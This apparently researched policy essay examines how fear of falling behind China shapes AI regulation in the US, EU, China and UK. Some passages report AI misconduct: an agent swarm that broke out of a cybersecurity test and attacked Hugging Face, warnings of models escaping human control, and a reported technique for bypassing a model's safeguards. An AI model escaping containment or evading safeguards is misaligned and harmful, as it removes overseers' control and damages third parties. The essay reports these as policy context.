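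The threats did not stop the states either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing which safeguards they will apply at each level of capability. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, little more than a week after Trump's December order. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

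The California and New York laws both regulate AI development, which a government in a race has most reason to leave unregulated. But both are milder than what legislators first wanted. Governor Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill in 2024, and Governor Hochul had New York's maximum fine for a first violation cut from $10 million to $1 million after heavy lobbying by the industry. Governors have less reason than presidents to think about China and more reason to think about local employers, so pressure from companies seems a likelier cause than fear of falling behind.

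### The voluntary review and the block on Anthropic's models

Trump cited the lead over China when he called off the order on frontier models in May 2026. Sacks had lobbied him before the decision. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced AI, had also lobbied him, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The industry was divided, as Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the voluntary scheme. Officials were also fighting over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should do the testing.

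Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the order, but he later told Trump that a future administration could easily make the reviews compulsory. As Lennett points out, the May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing in the same words as the final order, so Sacks's objection had more to do with future American governments than with the text. When Trump signed the order in June, the White House said it would not review every new model because doing so could have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation," a reason unrelated to China.

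Many of Trump's supporters wanted more regulation. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, joined more than 60 others in asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79 per cent supported government safety tests before release and 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the exact figures should be read with some caution, but Kahn describes other polls in which most Republicans worried about AI's effects on jobs and children.

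The strongest evidence that Washington will restrict AI during a race came ten days after Trump signed. On 12 June, a government letter to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had released Fable to the public that week. Mythos, the more capable system underneath it, was available only to selected partners. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the measure the government's "most significant step to date" to restrict access to the most advanced models.

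The government used export controls, the laws that limit which technology foreigners may obtain. Garekar explains that it had to, because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety. Trump's June order did not prevent this, because its clause ruling out compulsory licensing left powers under other laws untouched.

The government worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way to do it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws that the technique uncovered minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without bypassing any safeguards. The company had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards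 with outside experts, including the American government and Britain's AI institute. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Although the government had just ruled out licensing, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

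Fear of rivals seems to have helped cause this restriction. Export controls exist to keep technology from adversaries, and officials feared that China or Russia might turn the models into weapons. A government that refuses to slow its own developers can therefore still take a product off the market to keep a rival from using it.

But the administration may have had other motives, because it was in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official blamed the controls on how the company responded to problems with the release. Kahn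 had noted in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attracted less scrutiny than the first Mythos model despite being almost as capable. However, a grudge against Anthropic would not easily explain why officials later asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Within 18 months, the same president had repealed reporting rules, signed an order for a voluntary review and approved a block on two models. Fear of China was present throughout, so it cannot explain the change. The models had changed, starting with the first Mythos, whose ability to find flaws in the world's software alarmed the Treasury secretary in April. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered" a need for something it had dismantled in its first year. The new restrictions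 were voluntary or temporary, and fear of falling behind seems to have affected their form more than whether the government introduced any.

### Trump's refusal to slow down

Trump's clearest refusal came in September 2026, when he rejected a coordinated slowdown that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported. He answered that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." Taken alone, that answer would be a clear example of Abiri's regulation sacrifice.

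But Trump gave other reasons in the same few days. In a phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, he called the alarm "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. On social media he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president." Sacks accused the companies of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. He added that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without asking permission.

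A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would have no reason to slow down even if China had no AI industry. The dilemma in the game-theory models arises only for a government that takes the danger seriously. Trump dismissed the idea that people could lose control of AI, though his administration had taken the danger of hacking seriously enough to block two models three months earlier. His position on losing control looks more like disbelief than a choice between safety and staying ahead.

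That autumn Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. If distrust of China were the only obstacle, a president would want to find out whether China would accept the same limits. Trump may have thought that no agreement could be enforced, or that winning was worth more than joint safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson's position is closer to the dilemma in the models, since he wanted safety measures as well as the American edge. He also said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that relays American reports.

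### Why Congress has not passed a law

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, although members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page bill within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

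Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It too would override state AI laws.

The open dispute in both cases was over state laws. Companies want one national rule, many Democrats don't want to give up state protections for it, and some safety advocates think the proposed national rule is too weak. This dispute could have stopped a bill even if nobody had mentioned China. Fear of China did not prevent senators from drafting a power to block models, which goes well beyond Trump's voluntary review. But the draft doesn't commit anyone to act, and Garekar found in mid-September that congressional leaders had neither firm plans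 nor the will to regulate.

The November midterm elections may change this. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which Smith takes as a sign that investors expected a change. Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

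### Europe's delays

European governments worry about falling behind the United States as well as China, mostly for commercial reasons. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a 2024 report for the European Commission, that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. He counted heavy regulation among the causes. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the main parts of the AI Act for two years.

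They got about half of what they wanted. The Commission let the duties on general-purpose models begin on time in August 2025. That November it proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Parliament agreed to a delay in May 2026. The Commission had already, in 2025, withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

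The Commission's general argument for the delay was competitiveness, but it also argued that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. Without those details, the requirements were hard to meet. Lobbying also played a part, since companies had asked for a delay months before the Commission proposed one.

Europe postponed its rules on the use of AI but kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. This does not fit the idea that a government in a race will accept rules on use and resist rules on development. A likely reason for Europe's choice is that the rules on use affect banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, while the duties on the most capable models fall mainly on American companies. If so, European politicians were protecting domestic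 businesses from costs, which is regulatory competition more than a race to build the best model.

### China's rules and warnings

China is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a race makes regulation impossible. It is trying to overtake the United States, yet it has kept the extensive rules that Carr describes and added others, including a requirement since September 2025 that companies label AI-generated content.

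Many of these rules serve political control, so they do not prove that China puts safety ahead of the race. The 2023 regulation on generative AI, for example, requires content to uphold "core socialist values." China already censors newspapers and social media, and would probably have regulated chatbots whatever its rivals did. The final regulation was also softer than the draft, which held developers responsible for the truth of their training data. The final version calls on them to take effective measures to improve it. It also exempts systems that developers do not offer to the public, so a laboratory can build a powerful model for research without going through the process that applies to a public chatbot. The regulation calls for equal weight on development and security.

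A comprehensive AI law has made less progress. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. Concern for the industry may have been one reason, though China often tries out narrow regulations before it writes a broad statute. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from design to retirement, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

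In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on that risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Neither the essay nor the announcement is a law, and government adviser Gao Wen called development "paramount" a few weeks later. But the essay shows that concern about losing control of AI has reached the party's leading journal while the race is still on.

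Chinese officials are much less willing to accept limits that Americans propose. Amodei had said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. In response, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages. *Global Times* reflects the official line, so these remarks are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of its private reasoning. Still, a country that is behind has an obvious reason to refuse a slowdown designed to keep it there, and that reason does not apply to rules China writes for itself.

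### Britain's postponed bill

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. By February 2025 it had delayed the bill. Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Neither concern is about losing a race to China. A country with few frontier developers of its own has more reason to worry that an American company will put its next office or data centre elsewhere.

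On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called for an international agreement to keep humans in control. Yet he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), even though a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September.

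There are good reasons to seek an international agreement before passing a national law. A British law could not bind a laboratory that trains its models in California and sells nothing in Britain, and a common standard would keep Britain from losing investment to countries with looser rules. But an agreement may take years, and Britain could pass a modest law in the meantime, as California did. Burnham's position comes closest to that of a government that fears AI but still declines to regulate first, although the rivals include friendly countries competing for the same companies.

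### What each government adopted and dropped

The table covers January 2025 to early December 2026, plus older Chinese rules still in force. The last column lists the reasons officials or supporters gave publicly for dropping or delaying a restriction.

| Government | Restriction adopted | Restriction dropped or delayed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, president | Voluntary review of frontier models; 18-day block on two Anthropic models | Biden's reporting rules; review period cut from 90 days to 30 | American leadership, the lead over China, ideological bias, free speech |
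| United States, Congress | None | Federal AI bills; the Senate also rejected a ban on state AI laws | Loss of state protections; too little protection against advanced AI |
| California and New York | Laws on frontier developers | Tougher versions of both laws | Burden on companies; consistency between states |
| European Union | Duties on general-purpose models | Rules on high-risk uses; directive on compensation for AI harms | Competitiveness, unfinished standards, no prospect of agreement |
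| China | Filing, security assessments and content labels; promise of faster legislation | Comprehensive AI law left out of the 2025 plan; stricter draft on generative AI | Equal weight on development and security |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | Bill on the most powerful models | International principles first |

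## Does regulating AI cost a country its lead?

The safety rules that American states have passed so far would probably do little to shrink the United States' lead in AI. A long, deliberate slowdown could erase the lead, and how soon would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models. The fear of falling behind has a basis, because the lead is only months long and a slow approval process could take longer than that.

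Vice President JD Vance argued for racing at a summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry." He added that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, spying and propaganda. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. David Sacks responded to the release by saying that Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

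Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this reasoning works only if a short period of fast, unregulated development produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more to a nation's security than hurried development takes away.

### How long a lead lasts

As evidence on the first assumption, Abiri cites how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MATH, a mathematics test, the gap shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and, in 2024, nearly twelve times the private investment.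 Abiri argues that this happened because AI knowledge spreads easily. Costs fall quickly, developers publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

Percentages like these can make a lead look smaller than it is. If two models both answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will be almost the same, even if one company reached that level a year before the other. The number of months between them is a more useful measure. Epoch AI, a research group, and CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, each estimate this with an index that combines many tests and allows for how hard each one is. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) applied two indexes to Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. The percentages in the table come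 from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026); Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026); and the state newspaper article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

| Source of the estimate | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
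| Stanford AI Index | Published April 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

The two estimates for Kimi K3 differ because the Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, where Chinese models do best. Moonshot's own results had the same bias. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, but none of the 35 covered hacking, biology or long documents. The British and American governments tested its hacking ability and found it significantly below that of the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber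 Capabilities*, 2026). Hacking was the ability that most worried Washington when it blocked two Anthropic models in June.

Most of these figures also measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A government deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long a rival will take to reach today's American level, which is harder to estimate. In July, scaling01 expected Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.AI, to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in late December, eight to nine months after its launch. Z.AI has since fallen behind schedule, so the date for Z.AI looks optimistic.

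Abiri is right that rivals match any particular advance within months. But Epoch found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American, and the 2026 estimates still put China behind. The United States has stayed ahead by making new advances as China matched the old ones. This lead is more durable than Abiri's percentages suggest, though it doesn't give anyone a permanent monopoly on a dangerous capability.

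### What keeps China close

The American lead rests largely on computer chips. An analysis in an Anthropic policy paper, reported by the news site The Decoder, projected that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

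China has partly made up for the shortage of chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer might send an American model many questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found developers using increasingly sophisticated distillation methods, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Nobody has shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

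Abiri doubts that export controls can protect a lead. DeepSeek trained a strong model on chips that American rules later kept out of China, and Abiri thinks scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Events in November 2026 are the best evidence against this view so far. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed a planned November release of its flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. A new American rule, in force since 19 November, also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely.

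These accounts come from unnamed people and describe delays at two companies over a few months. They also give Abiri some support. Z.AI released a smaller model instead, GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. Still, the delays suggest that a government can protect a lead by keeping chips and model outputs away from a rival, without leaving its own developers unregulated.

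### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months may be worth more now than when Abiri wrote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research was probably the main cause of the speed-up.

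From September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year, so a six-month lead was equal to about 7 points. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same lead would be equal to about 14. Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI keeps improving the next generation of AI, a leader could also pull further ahead each month, and a close rival might never catch up.

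That would be a serious problem for Abiri's first objection only if the leader kept the speed-up to itself. METR measured one American company, and Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, including American models. The discovery that progress was accelerating led Dario Amodei to a very different conclusion from Sacks's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's growing ability to build its own successors was a reason to slow down, because it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

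### What safety rules cost

The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation enough to matter. China offers the closest comparison because it has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. Baidu, one of its largest technology companies, had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months while regulators completed the assessment. Most estimates of the American lead are no longer than that. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later passed in weeks, once officials had standardised the paperwork. The length of the delay evidently depends on how well officials run the assessments.

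*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, roughly estimates the cost of safety laws such as California's and New York's. It estimates that testing models for dangerous abilities costs about $25 million a year, or about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a model such as GPT-6, which it puts at $25 billion at least. People at AI companies told the author that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 per cent. Outside audits and a system for tracking chips' locations might add another 1 per cent.

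The essay then assumes that the United States has ten times China's computing power and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Extra costs of 2 per cent would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the loss is three to six days. By comparison, the essay cites a projection that selling China advanced chips could reduce the American advantage to about two times. Nvidia, Jensen Huang's company, has lobbied for such sales and argues that the chips are too weak to change the balance. The essay counters that they included the best chip on the market for its price. Sacks, who opposed safety rules because of China, also worked to loosen the chip controls.

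Those safety costs are one blogger's estimate, not figures from company accounts. They also leave out delay, the most plausible way for a rule to hurt. Scaling01 guesses that American laboratories' more thorough safety testing delays their releases by about a month. That need not set progress back by a month, because the company can use the finished model internally and train the next one while testers examine it. The company loses sales during that month, but the country's technical lead may hardly change. A rule that made researchers stop work until officials approved each step would slow progress far more.

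Much of Abiri's other evidence comes from different industries, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest. After Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration money from company fees in 1992, the median review time for a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator with deadlines can work faster. But copying drug regulation too closely would be risky, because even 9.9 months is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI.

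Britain's financial regulator runs a sandbox in which companies try out new products under supervision. Companies that joined raised 15 per cent more money and got authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual. However, the regulator chooses who takes part, and faster authorisation is not evidence that a regulated industry moves faster than an unregulated one. Abiri also quotes a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors said clear rules would do most to make the market in digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, grow, but this is weak evidence about frontier AI.

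Abiri considers environmental law the best evidence against a trade-off, and cites a review of 58 studies as proof that such law consistently encourages innovation. Another review Abiri cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, more cautiously found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that regulation could encourage innovation in cleaner technology. The equivalent in AI would be better safety methods, which may or may not help a company build more capable models. California's rules on zero-emission cars helped Tesla by creating demand for its cars, but a safety test doesn't create demand for a more powerful AI model.

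People who argue that regulation makes a country fall behind often point mainly to Europe, which regulates technology heavily and has few large technology companies. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), on which Abiri draws, Anu Bradford accepts that digital rules impose costs, especially on small companies, but blames Europe's weakness mostly on scattered capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If that is right, American politicians can't infer from Europe's record that a safety law would make them lose their lead. But Bradford's argument doesn't prove that such a law would impose no costs, because it concerns privacy and competition rules across the whole technology sector, not limits on training frontier models.

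Abiri concedes that bad regulation can do serious damage. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 per cent of small banks in one survey said they were spending more on compliance. This is a good reason to apply frontier rules only to the largest developers, as California does. For those developers, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Abiri's: safety rules probably don't speed up frontier AI, but light rules that officials administer quickly cost too little to decide who leads.

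### How far a leader can slow down

A deliberate slowdown is different because it is meant to cause delay. Amodei wants companies to pace AI development without giving up the American lead, so democracies acting alone could slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The following illustration of that limit uses invented numbers, except for the starting lead, which is close to the estimates above.

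Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides normally make one month's progress every month. If the leader drops to half speed and the follower keeps its pace, the gap closes by half a month every month and is gone after 12 months. In that time the leader makes six months' progress, so it gains six extra months for safety work, the same length as its original lead. A gentler slowdown doesn't change this total. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 24 months and the leader would still gain six extra months.

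The lead lasts longer if the follower copies the leader. Suppose half the follower's progress comes from its own work and half from copying, and the copied half slows down along with the leader. The follower then moves at three-quarters speed, the gap closes by a quarter of a month every month, and the lead lasts 24 months. In general, the extra time is the lead divided by the share of the follower's progress that comes from its own work.

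| Share of follower's progress copied from leader | Months until the lead is gone, with leader at half speed | Extra months for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| A quarter | 16 | 8 |
| Half | 24 | 12 |
| Three-quarters | 48 | 24 |

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. With a six-month lead, democracies could gain a year by slowing down alone only if half of China's progress came from copying, and two years only if three-quarters did. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want researchers to estimate what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, data and researchers from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage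 and other American sources. mtslive, in *America First*, also proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on what American models can already do, and admits that the hope of slowing rivals this way is speculation.

In one respect, the illustration probably overstates how long the lead would last. A follower six months behind still has six months' worth of American advances to copy, so its copying need not slow down as soon as the leader does. If it didn't slow at all, the lead would last only 12 months. American companies could reduce this problem by releasing new models more slowly than they develop them, but they would lose sales.

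Blocking distillation and restricting chips would slow the follower directly. If the longer gap between Moonshot's releases meant that Chinese progress fell to half speed, an American leader could also go at half speed and keep its entire lead. But one company's forecast is weak evidence about a whole country. And if China could no longer copy American models, it would depend more on its own work, so any further American slowdown would slow it less.

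### Whether being first makes a country safer

Even a lasting lead would not justify racing if racing left the leader less secure. Abiri sees such risks in three periods. In the near term, dropping rules on disclosure, liability and the labelling of AI-made content makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier. Later, without safety tests or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, models could help small groups make biological weapons that once required a state laboratory. In the long term, companies racing to build AGI might deploy systems that nobody can control. If a rival soon copies each advance, the leader then faces a rival with the same dangerous ability.

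People who favour racing answer that the worst outcome is for a hostile government to get these abilities first. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that a much stronger power need not fight to get what it wants, and that a weaker one would be foolish to challenge it. A 2018 study from the Center for a New American Security similarly argued that early leadership in AI could bring compounding advantages. Anthropic says democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Amodei shares the concern, though he asks for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

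The two sides are mostly worried about different dangers. A lead can help a country deter a rival's attack, but it does little to protect the country from an accident in its own laboratories. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An American lead over China would not prevent such an accident and might bring it sooner.

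Some rules can both protect a country's lead and make AI safer. California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, which matters as much for keeping secrets from China as for containing a dangerous system. Tracking the location of chips could help the United States stop smuggling now and help inspectors verify a future agreement. The security case for staying ahead is reasonable, and it supports rules like these at least as well as it supports having none.

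Racing without safeguards makes a country safer only if the danger from a rival's lead is greater than the added danger from rushing, and nobody has measured either. A government that expects China to use a short lead for conquest, and expects accidents to be small, could reasonably accept more risk than Abiri would. It would still need to show that the safeguards it dropped were slowing it down.

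### The dispute over whether there is a race

Some critics reject the idea of an AI race. Paul Scharre argues that military spending on AI is far too small to count as an arms race, though his objection applies only to military competition. The AI Now Institute asks who benefits from talk of a race. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, defended large American technology companies by saying that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up." China soon moved against its own giants, including Alibaba and Tencent, for abusing their market power. In 2021, twelve former security officials warned that breaking up American technology companies would help China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the industry. Those ties are a reason to ask for evidence from outside the companies, though they don't make the warning false.

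Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) challenges the idea that China is rushing ahead without rules. According to Abiri, the paper calls China's 2023 rules on generative AI "quite heavy-handed" and notes that Chinese analysts feared they would slow domestic companies more than Western ones. This is strong evidence against Sacks's claim that China would "obviously not" restrain its developers, but weaker evidence that China isn't competing. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and Gao Wen has described AI as decisive in the competition among major powers.

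China may be competing to apply AI widely rather than to build the first superintelligence. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, which relies mostly on private conversations, Chinese leaders expect to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, they accept being a year or two behind in models and hope to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. The essay suggests that a government expecting superintelligence soon would be less calm about the delay.

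American writers on both sides of the argument also stress the use of AI. McDonald and Burrows argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that a country's ability to deploy AI widely matters far more than having the most powerful model. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a consultancy's paper, argues that the United States should race and warns against "heavy-handed interventions," but it also says the contest will depend largely on who can innovate and spread AI around the world fastest.

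If they are right, governments have been worrying about the wrong rules. A safety test for a handful of frontier developers would hardly affect how quickly hospitals and factories adopt AI. A law like Colorado's original 2024 act, which required yearly assessments from institutions that use AI to make important decisions, could affect it much more, especially in small organisations without lawyers. Such a law might still be justified because it protects people from discrimination. But a government mainly concerned with competing with China would have more reason to examine such rules than to drop safety tests for frontier models.

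## What can laws that act as guardrails do, and where do they fail?

A law can make developers look for dangers in their models, report accidents and let inspectors in. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model or order the model off the European market. These laws are weakest before a model is released, because legislators wrote them mainly for products. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a pre-release test in July 2026, and lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's law applies.

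### The parts of a legal guardrail

A legal guardrail needs a trigger that determines who must comply, a duty, an inspector and a penalty. With a speed limit, the trigger is driving on the road, the duty is to stay below the limit, the inspector is a police officer with a radar gun and the penalty is a fine. For AI, the trigger is often the hardest part to write.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
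|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | EU duties on the largest general-purpose models | Smaller models that are just as capable |
| Use | EU rules on AI that screens job applicants | Accidents during training and testing |
| Capability | Classified hacking tests under Trump's June order | Dangerous abilities that nobody tested for |

The June order has a trigger and an inspector, but it is voluntary, so it imposes no duty or penalty. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have all four.

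### What the Commission can now do

The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its computers secure. They must also assess and reduce risks such as the model enabling large cyberattacks, helping people make biological weapons, or escaping human control.

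Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, but the Act still binds both.

The European Commission can now demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, examine the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for any access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the source code and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the officials do.

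According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it must first find an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

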